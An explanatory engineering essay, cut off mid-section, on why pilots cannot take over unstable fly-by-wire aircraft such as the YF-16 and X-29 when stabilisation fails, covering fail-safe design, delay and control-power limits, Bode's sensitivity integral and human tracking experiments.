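# Why humans cannot take over some automated systems when they fail, and what that means for design

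## What a human needs in order to take over a failed system

When the pilot of a fly-by-wire fighter such as the F-16 pulls back on the stick, sensors measure the force of the hand and send an electrical signal to a flight computer, which works out how far the tail surfaces should turn and commands them to that position. The computer also keeps the aircraft stable by constantly making small corrections that stop the nose from swinging away from where it points. The pilot doesn't ask for these corrections and hardly notices them. If they stop, the pilot still knows where to go but cannot make the corrections by hand.

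A takeover happens when a person assumes a control task that automation was doing, usually because the automation has failed or reached its limits. Designers of airliners, cars and industrial plants often rely on a person being able to do this, and sometimes they are right to. The unstable fighter aircraft helps show when that reliance is justified, because it is a case where even a skilled and alert pilot cannot take over.

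### Stability, and why designers give it up

Static stability is an aircraft's first tendency after a disturbance such as a gust. *Aircraft Stability & Control*, a chapter of an Embry-Riddle aeronautics textbook, distinguishes three cases. An aircraft with positive stability starts back towards its original attitude, one with neutral stability stays in the new attitude, and one with negative stability moves further away. Similarly, a nudged marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, stays where the nudge leaves it on a flat table, and rolls off the top of an upturned bowl, faster the further it gets. Designers give most aircraft positive stability so that an average pilot can fly them safely with modest effort.

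Relaxed static stability means deliberately moving the design towards the upturned bowl to improve performance. Anderson's *Development of an Active Fly-by-Wire Flight Control System* explained the benefits for the YF-16, the prototype that General Dynamics was flying in early 1974. In a conventionally balanced aircraft at subsonic speed, the total lift acts behind the centre of gravity. Keeping the aircraft in balance requires reducing the tail's lift, which leaves the whole aircraft with less lift at a given angle to the airflow. With the centre of gravity further back, the tail balances the aircraft by adding lift. The aircraft gains total lift and loses some drag, so it can sustain tighter turns and fly further, and the lighter loads on the tail save a little weight. However, the flight control system has to supply the stability that the airframe no longer has.

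This example doesn't apply to every fighter, because only some are unstable. SlashGear's *Why Fighter Jets Are Inherently Unstable* generalises in its title but says "some" further down. The YF-16 was unstable in pitch only at subsonic and transonic speeds; in supersonic flight, the lift acts behind the centre of gravity in both stable and unstable designs. The F-111, an earlier combat aircraft from the same company, had electronic stability augmentation but also kept mechanical controls, so its crew could fly it safely if the electronics failed.

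One failed computer does not usually mean loss of control either. In the YF-16, each input from the stick or a motion sensor enters the system as four separate signals on four independent branches. The system compares three of them and uses the middle value, so one faulty signal does not reach the tail. If one of the three differs too much from the other two, the fourth replaces it at once. If another then fails, the system uses the smaller of the two that remain, so the aircraft can keep flying after losing two branches. The electrical supply is also redundant, with one generator on the engine, a standby generator that runs on hydraulic power, and batteries that last about ten minutes if both generators stop.

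The YF-16 had made 31 flights at the time, totalling less than 34 hours, all in the unstable configuration, including take-offs and landings. That record shows the arrangement can work but provides almost no evidence about rare failures. Anderson relied more on the F-111, whose triple electronics had suffered one known double failure in over 350,000 flight hours, after which the pilot landed without incident. Even that record is mainly evidence about faults that occur one at a time, rather than common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several branches together. The pilot has nothing to take over once the whole stabilising function is lost, whatever the cause.

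### Three conditions for takeover

The YF-16's designers decided against a backup mechanical linkage from the stick to the tail. They reasoned that it would be useless, because a pilot cannot control an unstable aeroplane without full-time augmentation. By this reasoning, a pilot can have hold of the controls without being able to control the aeroplane, though people tend to treat the two as the same.

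A person can take over a failed system only if it diverges slowly enough for them to correct it. Most people can balance a broom upright on the palm of a hand. A pencil is unstable in the same way, but nobody can balance one because it falls too quickly for eye and hand to follow. Anderson's premise is therefore too strong as a general law, since people can control some unstable things, but it holds for aircraft that diverge too quickly for a pilot to correct. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903, which *Aircraft Stability & Control* describes as "barely stable", diverged slowly enough that its pilot could control it with constant corrections. Whether a pilot can control a given aircraft depends on how quickly a small deviation grows, which engineers can calculate.

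The operator also needs a working connection to the controls. Manual reversion is a design feature that lets the operator move the controls with little or no help from the computers. The F-111 had this feature, but the YF-16 did not. The connection includes the machinery that supplies the force to move the controls. Hydraulic actuators move the YF-16's surfaces, and neither a pilot nor a computer can move the tail without hydraulic pressure, so the aircraft carries an emergency power unit that starts when the pressure falls.

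The person also has to notice the problem and understand it in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that it is not enough for people to have some way to change a machine's course, since they may lack the information to know that they should use it. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because they cannot sense their body's position. If a machine processes data faster than people can follow, it may be too late to stop it by the time anyone knows they should. Wiener gave the example of a car that hits a wall before the driver can see the danger and brake.

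Wiener attributed the problem to a mismatch in speed, writing that "man and machine operate on two distinct time scales". He was discussing machines that learn, and his main example was a draughts program that came to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He gave no measurements of human reaction, but he extended the point to any two controllers of very different speed, whichever is faster. It applies to flight control with little adjustment.

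People also need practice to understand a failed system in time, and automation tends to remove that practice. At a discussion that the Flight Safety Foundation reported, an audience member complained that the industry expects crews to take over manually whenever something malfunctions, yet normally has them use the automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing, with little or no opportunity to maintain their manual flying skills. Others there agreed. This is testimony rather than measurement, though David Woods of Ohio State University, one of the presenters, replied that specialists had identified the problem as early as 1996.

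Failures can also be hard to notice. Leveson (2003) pointed out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. There may then be no fault to trigger a warning light, so the person has to work out from the behaviour of the whole system that something is wrong.

All three conditions have to hold, and they fail for different reasons. A car on a motorway drifts out of its lane slowly and its steering wheel still works, so recovery depends on whether the driver is watching. Better alarms and more training could help that driver, but not the pilot of a fighter that has lost all stabilisation, who may know at once what has happened and still be too slow to correct it.

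### What can happen instead

When automation fails, it can hand control to a person, bring the system to a safe state, or continue on a backup. If none of these works, people can abandon the machine. Many systems use several of these fallbacks in turn.

Automatic landing in fog is a well-developed example of handing control to a person. A landing system is fail-passive if a failure disconnects the automation without upsetting the aircraft. A definition shared among pilots on the forum PPRuNe, under the title *Fail-passive Automatic Landing System*, requires that the failure cause no significant deviation of flight path or attitude and no significant loss of trim. The system does not complete the landing, so the pilot takes control. Typically, two autopilots are compared automatically. The comparison can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the prudent course is to disconnect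 and give the pilot an aircraft that is still in trim and on its path.

A pilot may have to take over an aircraft that needs immediate correction. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, guidance from the American aviation regulator, includes a specimen flight manual with a caution about going around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) with one engine out. If the autopilot disconnects during the go-around, the aircraft can yaw and roll widely because the autopilot is no longer holding the rudder against the uneven thrust. The pilot has to take over the rudder immediately.

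A human does not need to take over if the system can simply stop. A safe state is a condition in which people can leave the system alone without it causing harm, such as a train at rest, and a fail-safe system is one whose failures lead to such a state. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, when engineers arranged the circuits so that a broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop". This design makes the unpowered condition the safe one, so a loss of power leads to a safe state. IEEE distinguishes fail-safe design from redundancy, which adds spare components but does not guarantee a safe outcome once the spares run out. Aviation uses the term more loosely. Leveson counts redundancy among the techniques of "fail-safe design" in commercial aircraft, so the phrase does not imply that an aircraft has a safe state to fall back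 on.

An aircraft in flight often has no safe state in which it can simply stop. Leveson compared aviation with nuclear power. Both industries are conservative about new designs, concentrate on component failure and rely heavily on redundancy, but a nuclear power plant can use shutdown as a primary safety measure, while shutting down systems on an aircraft "is not always an option". A crew can switch off a burning engine or a faulty autopilot, but it cannot end the flight in mid-air. Reactor operators can end the nuclear reaction where the plant stands, although the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

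In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) generalized from cases like this, arguing that people want a procedure that safely passes control from an AI system to humans or to other AI systems. Defining shutdown as the point at which the system stops exerting control over its surroundings could be extremely dangerous if the system is driving a car or flying an aircraft. Ordinary shutdown is then a handoff in which nothing needs controlling afterwards. They suggested testing a handoff by whether the system enters a state from which a human controller can proceed safely.

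A crew can often take over an airliner that is in trim at cruising height, provided the controls work and the crew is attentive. A pilot cannot take over a fighter in the unstable part of its flight range, because whatever attitude the computer leaves it in, the nose will begin to diverge. Control has to pass to another machine. Critch and Krueger warned against assuming that a handoff method that works in one setting will work in the next. A good way of passing control from one car to one driver may fail with an automated air traffic control system, where several human controllers would have to coordinate before any of them could act.

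A fail-operational system passes control to another machine after a failure, so the automatic function continues. For landing, Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* ties the term to an alert height, a set height above the runway. If a failure occurs below that height, the system can still complete the approach, flare and landing automatically, and from then on it works as a fail-passive system. In the FAA's specimen manual, the display shows the crew LAND 3 when the system is fail-operational and LAND 2 when it is fail-passive. This kind of backup delays the need for a person but does not remove it. EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022), the European certification rules for operations in poor visibility, therefore includes guidance on the safety of manual landings after a loss of automatic control for both fail-operational and fail-passive systems.

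The YF-16's four branches are fail-operational too. But while pilots can fly an airliner by hand once its spare autopilots have failed, an unstable fighter has no manual mode to fall back on when all its branches fail. Its pilot needs an ejection seat, which saves the pilot but abandons the aircraft.

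## How fast an unstable aircraft diverges, and the limits of any controller

Whether a person can control an unstable aircraft depends on how fast a deviation grows, how late the correction arrives and how much force the control surfaces can apply. The same factors limit computers, which react sooner than people but still take some time. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, explained these limits in a December 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989). His main example was Grumman's X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. The printed version (Stein, 2003) added notes on later developments.

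### What designers gain from instability

Like the YF-16, the X-29 used relaxed stability to reduce drag, according to a NASA fact sheet (2021). Its designers put a canard, a small balancing surface, ahead of the wing. Trippensee and Lux (1987), in *X-29A Forward-Swept-Wing Flight Research Program Status*, reported that relaxed stability let the canard push upwards and provide some of the lift. They also cited design studies with predicted drag reductions of 10 to 20 per cent, but those studies compared forward-swept wings with aft-swept ones, so the figure does not measure the benefit of instability alone.

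Instability also helps an aircraft respond faster to the pilot, because the airframe does not resist a change of attitude. The drawbacks include the need for better sensors, faster computers, redundant controls and larger actuators that use more power, according to *Handling Qualities of Unstable Highly Augmented Aircraft*, a 1991 AGARD review by a NATO working group.

Engineers measure an aircraft's instability by its static margin, which is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the point where changes in lift act, given as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. If the margin is negative, that point is ahead of the centre of gravity, so the extra lift from a raised nose pushes the nose higher. Trippensee and Lux gave the X-29's margin as -35 per cent at low speed and -27 per cent at Mach 0.90. Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*,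 put it at nearly -40 per cent, compared with -5 and -8 per cent for two earlier unstable research aircraft, and likened the X-29 to a reversed weather vane.

The X-29 was this unstable because its designers wanted efficient flight at transonic and supersonic speeds. As with the YF-16, the lift moves back in supersonic flight, so an aircraft that is close to neutrally stable at supersonic speed becomes strongly unstable when it slows down. Stein reported that, for the same reason, Boeing's designers thought unstable fly-by-wire airliners were unlikely unless they were supersonic.

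### The time available to recover

The static margin does not say how quickly the aircraft diverges, which also depends on its speed, its inertia and the density of the air. Suppose a gust turns the nose by a small angle x₀. The force pushing the nose further away is roughly proportional to the angle, so the deviation soon grows exponentially:

x(t) = x₀ e^(λt)

Here λ is the growth rate. Control engineers call it the unstable pole and quote it in radians per second. The time to double, T, is the time at which e^(λT) equals 2, so

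T = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

The time left to recover is the time to double multiplied by the number of doublings before the deviation becomes too large to correct. For illustration, a deviation that starts at 1 degree and becomes too large to correct at 16 degrees allows four doublings. These take 0.6 seconds if the time to double is 0.15 seconds, 8 seconds if it is 2 seconds, and 24 seconds if it is 6 seconds. Within that time, the operator has to notice the deviation, decide what to do and move the controls, and the control surfaces have to respond.

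Better warning helps much less when divergence is fast. An operator who notices the deviation at half a degree gains one more doubling time, which is 6 seconds in the slowest of these cases but only 0.15 seconds in the fastest.

AGARD gave times to double for four unstable aircraft. Engineers made the Jaguar, a stable aircraft, unstable in stages by adding ballast at the back and extensions at the wing roots. The EAP and the Rafale A were British and French demonstrators for later fighters.

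| Aircraft | Time to double (s) | Growth rate λ (rad/s) | Time for four doublings (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29, worst case | 0.15 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| EAP, worst case | 0.18 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Fly-by-wire Jaguar, most unstable version | 0.25 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Rafale A | about 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Sources differ slightly on how fast the X-29 diverges. Gera gave a doubling time of 0.14 seconds at the highest dynamic pressure, where the air pushes hardest on the aircraft. Stein used a growth rate of 6 rad/s, which means doubling in about 0.12 seconds. Grauer re-examined detailed NASA models of the aircraft in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (2025) and found growth rates of up to 5.2 rad/s, or doubling in 0.13 seconds. At approach speed, the same models gave about 1.5 rad/s, or nearly half a second. The static margin is more negative at low speed,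 but the slower air exerts less force, so the nose takes longer to swing away.

### How delay limits control

A controller always acts on slightly old information. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it saw τ seconds ago, with a strength, or gain, of K:

dx/dt = λx(t) − Kx(t − τ)

The gain has to exceed λ, or the correction is too weak to stop the growth. But if it is too large, the correction keeps arriving after the deviation has changed, and pushes the aircraft into growing oscillations. At the upper limit, the oscillation neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting a steady oscillation of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions:

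K cos(ωτ) = λ and K sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing the second by the first, and writing θ for ωτ, gives

tan θ / θ = 1 / (λτ)

For any angle θ between zero and a quarter turn, tan θ is larger than θ, so the left side of the equation is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in this range only if λτ is below 1, and the system is then stable for gains between λ and λ/cos θ. As λτ approaches 1, θ shrinks to zero and the two limits meet. Once λτ reaches 1, no proportional gain is both high enough to stop the divergence and low enough to avoid the oscillation.

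With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this controller can stop a divergence only if λ is below 5 rad/s, which means the divergence takes more than about 0.14 seconds to double. This limit assumes an attentive operator who does nothing else, and the 0.2 seconds is a round figure, not a measured human delay.

By this formula, the X-29 is close to the limit. With AGARD's time to double of 0.15 seconds, λτ is 0.92, and the gain must lie within a band about 12 per cent wide to be stable. With Stein's growth rate of 6 rad/s, λτ is 1.2 and no gain is stable. For an aircraft that doubles in 2 seconds, the highest stable gain is about 22 times the lowest, so an operator can misjudge the correction badly and still keep control. AGARD concluded that a pilot could not control the X-29 without augmentation, and did not treat it as a borderline case.

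The limit of 1 applies to proportional feedback. A controller that also responds to how fast the deviation is changing can tolerate a somewhat longer delay. People respond this way when they anticipate a movement. However, lags in a real aircraft's sensors and actuators reduce the operator's allowable delay.

A delay in the aircraft's response to the pilot matters less when a computer is stabilising the aircraft. According to AGARD, the X-29's original control system had an equivalent delay of about 180 milliseconds between the pilot's force on the stick and the response in pitch. Pilots found the initial response sluggish, but they could fly the aircraft because the computer's much faster corrections did not depend on the pilot's input.

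### How limited control power creates a point of no return

Even an instant response cannot recover every deviation, because control surfaces can push only so hard. If u is the effect of the controls, and U is the largest effect they can have in either direction, then

dx/dt = λx + u, with u between −U and U

The best response to a positive deviation x is full opposite control, which changes the deviation at a rate of λx − U. The deviation shrinks only if this rate is negative, which requires x to be less than U/λ. The same limit applies in the other direction. Beyond it, the deviation grows even under full opposite control, so neither a person nor a computer can recover the aircraft.

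Faster divergence therefore reduces both the time between doublings and the number of doublings available. If, for illustration, full control can move the nose at 10 degrees a second, the limit is about 29 degrees when the time to double is 2 seconds and about 2 degrees when it is 0.15 seconds. The earlier example kept the limit at 16 degrees throughout, so it overstated the number of doublings available in the fast aircraft.

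Delay shrinks the recoverable set further. An operator who waits 0.2 seconds before applying full control can recover the aircraft only if the deviation is still within the limit by then. This delay reduces the largest recoverable starting deviation by 7 per cent when the time to double is 2 seconds, and by 60 per cent when it is 0.15 seconds. A computer's main advantage is that it loses less of the set to delay, but it cannot extend the set beyond U/λ.

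An aircraft's control surfaces also have to balance it and carry out the pilot's commands, so only part of their movement is available for stabilisation. In *Design Challenges Faced by Actively Stabilized High-Performance Aircraft*, Takahashi (2025) noted that surfaces typically move about 30 degrees each way, and inferred from American military standards that designers can reserve about a quarter of the control power for active stabilisation. Surfaces must move further in thin air because each degree of movement has less effect. In his calculation for the X-15 rocket plane at Mach 3, damping a pitching motion of 20 degrees a second took 4.4 degrees of surface movement at 60,000 feet and 13 degrees at 100,000 feet. His examples were all statically stable airframes, but an unstable aircraft has the same limits on its surfaces.

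Limits on the speed of the control surfaces have a similar effect. Stein simulated an idealised X-29 controller with such limits and gave it progressively larger commands. It handled small commands, though with an overshoot of about 100 per cent. Once the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. A pilot's command can therefore push an unstable aircraft out of its recoverable set, so Stein advised designers to limit the commands an operator can give.

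Stein also applied the idea to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, in what he called his own very simplified interpretation. At low power, more steam in that type of reactor increased the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. From the recorded rise in power, he estimated a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 rad/s, which means that power doubled every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. The operators had withdrawn most of the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted its three available banks of rods at full speed, but they provided too little control and acted too slowly. Stein argued that the automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant if the operators had left it connected.

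### Bode's integral and the X-29

The delay limit shows whether control is possible, but a barely stable system is not safe to fly. A gust or a small error in the designers' model of the aircraft could make the system unstable. Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral helps show how much margin a controller can have.

The integral uses the sensitivity function, S, which compares the error left with feedback to the error without it at each frequency of disturbance. If S has a size below 1, feedback is helping, and if it is above 1, feedback is making the error worse. It equals 1/(1 + L), where L is the combined response of the aircraft and the controller around the feedback loop. Grauer stated the integral for one input and one output, provided that L falls off quickly enough at high frequencies:

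∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

Here ω is frequency and the pᵢ are the unstable poles, so the right-hand side is πλ for an aircraft with a single unstable growth rate λ. The logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, is zero for a stable system and positive for an unstable one, whatever stabilising controller engineers choose. Reducing sensitivity to slow disturbances therefore always increases it for faster ones, and in an unstable aircraft the total increase must exceed the total reduction by an amount that grows with the rate of divergence.

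Stein called this quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Nearly all the dirt has to fit below a certain frequency, which Stein called the available bandwidth, Ωₐ, because engineers can predict and shape an aircraft's response only up to that point. Without this limit, a designer could spread the dirt so thinly over an endless range of high frequencies that it did no harm.

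This explains why people can balance a broom but not a pencil. For a stick with its mass at the far end, the growth rate λ is √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is now the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein took a human operator's available bandwidth, Ωₐ, to be about 2 Hz, or 10 to 15 rad/s. If the operator keeps sensitivity equal across that range, it reaches its lowest possible peak, e^(πλ/Ωₐ), which rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half. The X-29's growth rate of 6 rad/s corresponds to a stick about a foot long. Stein did not expect a pilot to manage that without automatic help, "at least for very long".

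A computer has more bandwidth than a pilot. Stein began his X-29 calculation by estimating the available bandwidth. He put the sensors at 120 rad/s or more, the aerodynamics at about 100 and the actuators at about 70. The flight computers could pass signals accurately only up to 30 or 40 rad/s, and the fuselage began to bend at about 40, so he used 40 rad/s.

He then assumed the most favourable simple shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the highest frequency at which the aircraft needs good control. It stays at a constant peak, Mₛ, from there to the available bandwidth, and returns to 1 beyond it. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

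Ω₁(ln Mₛ − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln Mₛ = πλ

which simplifies to

Mₛ = e^((πλ + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

With λ = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the exponent is about 0.55 and the peak is about 1.7 (Stein read about 1.75 from his graph). Even with this favourable shape, feedback would make disturbances at the worst frequencies about 75 per cent larger. At the same growth rate, a human operator with a bandwidth of 12.5 rad/s would face a peak of at least 4.5, even with no requirement for good control at low frequencies.

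The calculation also showed why the X-29 could not meet the usual military standard. The standard required a gain margin of 6 decibels, so that the loop would stay stable if its gain doubled or halved, and a phase margin of 45 degrees, to allow for extra lag. Stein's best simple design reached a phase margin of only 35 degrees. Several teams had used advanced design software to search for an acceptable controller and had argued for years over who was making the mistake, but none could have succeeded under those constraints. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. AGARD reported that they halved the margins, to 3 decibels at high frequencies and 22.5 degrees of phase.

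The X-29 then completed its test programme without incident, and AGARD found that pilots generally did not notice its instability. This is good evidence that reduced margins can be enough in a closely supervised programme. But AGARD warned that the reduced margins were acceptable only because engineers monitored the control system in real time on every flight, which an air force could hardly do for a whole fleet.

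Stein concluded from his curves that, as a rule of thumb, the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. The X-29's was less than seven times. If the rule carries over to a human operator with an available bandwidth of 10 to 15 rad/s, the growth rate can be at most 1 to 1.5 rad/s, which means a time to double of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. That is several times longer than the delay limit of 0.14 seconds because the rule leaves room for disturbances and errors.

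The French contribution to AGARD disagreed, claiming that combat aircraft have no practical limit on instability. But the Rafale A doubled its deviation in about 0.4 seconds, a growth rate of 1.7 rad/s. Stein's rule requires only 17 rad/s of bandwidth at that rate, so the designers could meet their targets without approaching the limit that the X-29 reached.

### The X-59 and a correction to Stein

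The X-59 is a long, slender aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin built to fly supersonically with a quieter sonic boom. Its worst growth rate is about 3.1 rad/s, according to Grauer, or roughly half the X-29's. At that rate, a deviation doubles in about 0.22 seconds. Even so, its designers struggled to meet the standard margins at some flight conditions.

Grauer first checked Stein's work and found that 40 rad/s was a reasonable bandwidth for the X-29, but that Stein had explained it wrongly. The airframe's first bending modes began at about 70 rad/s, and the computers were fast enough. The main limit was the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s. The control law partly compensated with lead, which anticipates a signal by responding to its trend. This raised the effective bandwidth from about 25 to 40 rad/s.

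Stein described available bandwidth as a limit that the hardware imposes before anyone designs a controller. Grauer's result shows that it also depends on the controller, which makes Stein's method harder to use early in a design. An engineer who took the actuators' 20 rad/s as the available bandwidth would have predicted a peak sensitivity of about 3 for the X-29 and might have judged the aircraft less robust than it was. But the most unstable of Grauer's detailed models had peaks of 2.0 and 2.7, above Stein's 1.75, so the real aircraft was less robust than Stein's simple calculation suggested.

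The X-59 uses the same type of actuator as the X-29, but its structure begins to bend at about 33 rad/s, roughly half the frequency of the X-29's. The controller has to avoid exciting this bending, so the designers could not add as much phase lead. The X-59's slower divergence helps, but the narrower range of usable frequencies removes much of this benefit. The X-59 also has a large pitch inertia, and the shape that quiets its sonic boom constrains the design.

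Both aircraft therefore needed an exception to the standard margins. The X-59's engineers argued that the military margins cover the whole life of a service aircraft, and worked out lower ones for their own aircraft and mission. Grauer used Stein's formula to predict the X-59's robustness from its hardware, but the predictions were too optimistic. When he measured the margins directly in 203 models of different flight conditions, he judged them acceptable. He concluded that Bode's integral gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a design, and that engineers should still rely on detailed models and simulations.

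Flight tests have so far agreed with those models. The X-59 first flew in October 2025, according to NASA (2026), and Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reported that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June 2026. dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* relayed NASA's assessment after 25 flights that the aircraft closely matched its simulations and had shown no unexpected instability. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reported more than 40 flights by the end of October. This evidence is NASA's account of its own aircraft, flown by test pilots under close observation, so it supports the reduced margins for research flying rather than for everyday service.

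### What linear theory leaves out

Bode's integral and the delay limit assume a linear system, in which twice the deviation produces twice the force and twice the correction. That is a good approximation for small movements. At larger angles, the airflow changes and deviations grow at a different rate. The controls also reach their limits, and a design with acceptable margins in the linear analysis may suddenly become uncontrollable. Limits on how fast the control surfaces could move contributed to crashes of the Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29.

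A controller can also fail to correct very small movements. Gera noted that the X-29's actuators had some hysteresis, so a small range of commands produced no effective correction. Within that range, the aircraft was not effectively stabilised, and its nose might drift and return in a small, continuing oscillation. The control system also changed its behaviour as the wheels left or touched the ground, and engineers were unsure whether their simulators had reproduced the exact order of events.

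The simplest form of the integral also covers only one input and one output, while a modern aircraft has several control surfaces and sensors. This mattered less for the X-29 in pitch, because its control system combined the feedback into a single signal at one point, where engineers could measure the whole loop. For aircraft without such a point, *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*, by Lavretsky and Wise, extends the integral to several inputs and outputs, though it still assumes a linear system. It uses X-29 data as its example.

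Engineers therefore use simulation to find the edge of the recoverable set. The British engineers behind the fly-by-wire Jaguar and the EAP told AGARD that it was "absolutely essential" to use accurate non-linear models and test them at extremes, because saturated controls could be catastrophic. The X-29's test team ran such simulations before flights. In one session, pilots made the large, violent control movements they might make in an emergency, while engineers varied the aircraft's assumed aerodynamics.

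## Experiments on people controlling unstable machines and taking over from automation

People use "reaction time" for results from two kinds of experiment. One kind tests how quickly an unstable machine can diverge before an attentive person loses control of it. A pilot who is already balancing an unstable aircraft takes about a fifth of a second to turn what they see into a movement of the controls. The other kind measures how long a person takes to start controlling the machine, including the time to notice the failure, look at the road and decide what to do. A driver who looks up from a phone to find that the car has stopped steering may need several seconds.

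### The critical tracking task

In *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966) devised a test of how unstable a marker a person can control. The participant uses a control stick to keep the marker in the centre of a display. Like the aircraft in the earlier equations, the marker diverges at a growth rate λ. The apparatus starts with a low λ and raises it automatically until the participant loses control of the marker. The score is the value of λ at that moment.

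At a low growth rate, one person can control the marker with gentle corrections and another with strong ones. As λ rises, the range of workable corrections narrows until only one way of controlling the marker is left. Everyone therefore ends the trial controlling it in much the same way, which makes their scores comparable. Jex and colleagues measured how participants responded to the marker and found that the task did constrain them in this way. The score depended mainly on each person's effective time delay, the lag between what they see and the resulting control movement.

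The delay limit worked out earlier implies that a person who can barely keep a marker with a growth rate of 5 rad/s under control has an effective delay of about 0.2 seconds, or slightly more if they anticipate its movement.

*Control of Unstable Systems*, a NASA conference paper by Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, gives the limits as time constants (1/λ, about 1.4 times the time to double). It puts the ultimate limit for a well-practised person at about 0.2 seconds with a car's steering wheel and 0.15 seconds with a stiff aircraft stick, which senses force and hardly moves. At these limits, the deviation doubles every 0.14 and 0.10 seconds respectively.

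Inexperienced people could control an object only if its time constant was above about 0.5 seconds, meaning that an uncorrected error took at least about 0.35 seconds to double. That is still fast, and it suggests that an ordinary person with full concentration can control a surprisingly unstable object.

### Limits for pilots in simulators and aircraft

Allen and colleagues collected nine studies from between 1954 and 1983 of how unstable a system people could control. Taylor and Day (1961) found in simulators and flight tests that practised pilots could control a sideways divergence that doubled in as little as 0.28 seconds. Jex and Cromwell (1962), who combined theory with experiments on pitch control, reported a shortest controllable doubling time of 0.23 seconds. Sadoff and colleagues (1961) also studied pitch but found a much longer limit of 0.58 seconds.

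| Operator and task | Time constant (s) | Time to double (s) | Growth rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadoff and colleagues, pitch control | 0.84 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Taylor and Day, practised pilots, sideways control | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Jex and Cromwell, pitch control | 0.33 | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| Inexperienced operators, overall | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Well-practised vehicle operators, overall | 0.3 | 0.21 | 3.3 |
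| Ultimate limit, steering wheel | 0.2 | 0.14 | 5.0 |
| Ultimate limit, stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 | 0.10 | 6.7 |

The last four rows are Allen and colleagues' summary of the whole collection, which also included Washizu and Miyajima's (1965) study of pilots' sideways control and Young and Meiry's (1965) study, which gave participants motion cues as well as visual ones. The studies used different controls and kinds of movement, so part of the spread probably comes from the task rather than the people. Even so, the results for trained pilots all lie within a factor of about three, and none is close to a tenth of a second.

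The X-29's deviation doubled every 0.15 seconds in the worst case, which is just inside the ultimate limit for a stiff stick. On these figures alone, a highly practised pilot might have kept control of the aircraft for a while. AGARD's judgement that a pilot could not control it without augmentation is still reasonable, because a pilot has to do much more than keep one marker in the centre of a display.

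### Why safe flying needs a much slower divergence

The critical tracking task ends when the participant loses control, so it measures the level of instability at which staying in control takes all of a person's capacity. A pilot at that limit could not read an instrument, answer the radio or deal with a gust, and would lose control within a fraction of a second of glancing away. An aircraft that a pilot has to land must be far less unstable than that.

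Aviation standards include this margin. The American military specification MIL-F-8785C allowed a pitch divergence only at the lowest of its three levels of flying qualities, where the pilot can still control the aircraft safely but the workload is excessive or the mission suffers. Even then, the divergence had to take at least six seconds to double, which is about 60 times the ultimate limit with a stiff stick and about 20 times Taylor and Day's limit for practised pilots.

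Civil rules set the same kind of margin in words. In *Flying Qualities of Relaxed Static Stability Aircraft*, McRuer and Myers (1982) reviewed the American airworthiness regulations for the FAA and pointed to a key requirement that an aircraft not need exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength. An aircraft as hard to control as the limit measured in the critical tracking task would not meet this requirement, because reaching that limit takes all the alertness a person has. To make the wording less vague, they proposed that test pilots use a version of the Cooper-Harper scale, on which a pilot rates an aircraft from 1 to 10 for how well it performs and how hard they have to work. The FAA would then class the ratings as a pass or a fail.

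Schuler and Dahl (1982) concluded in *Proposed Revisions to MIL-F-8785C Related to Flight Safety of Augmented Aircraft* that a criterion based on time to double alone was invalid. Under contract to the US Air Force, they used Boeing's simulator to study approach and landing in unstable aircraft. They varied how fast the aircraft diverged, how it responded to the stick, how much turbulence it met, and how far and how fast its tail surfaces could move. Three pilots flew instrument approaches, visual approaches and touchdowns, and rated each version of the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale.

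The mathematics of pitch shows why. At constant speed, engineers can write the response of an unstable aircraft's pitch angle θ to the pilot's stick force F as

θ/F = K(s + z) / [s(s − λ)(s + b)]

The symbol s stands for the rate at which a signal changes, and λ is the growth rate, which sets the time to double. K is how sensitive the aircraft is to the stick. The term in b describes a part of the response that dies away by itself, and it adds a lag of about 1/b seconds between the pilot's command and its effect. The term in z partly offsets this lag.

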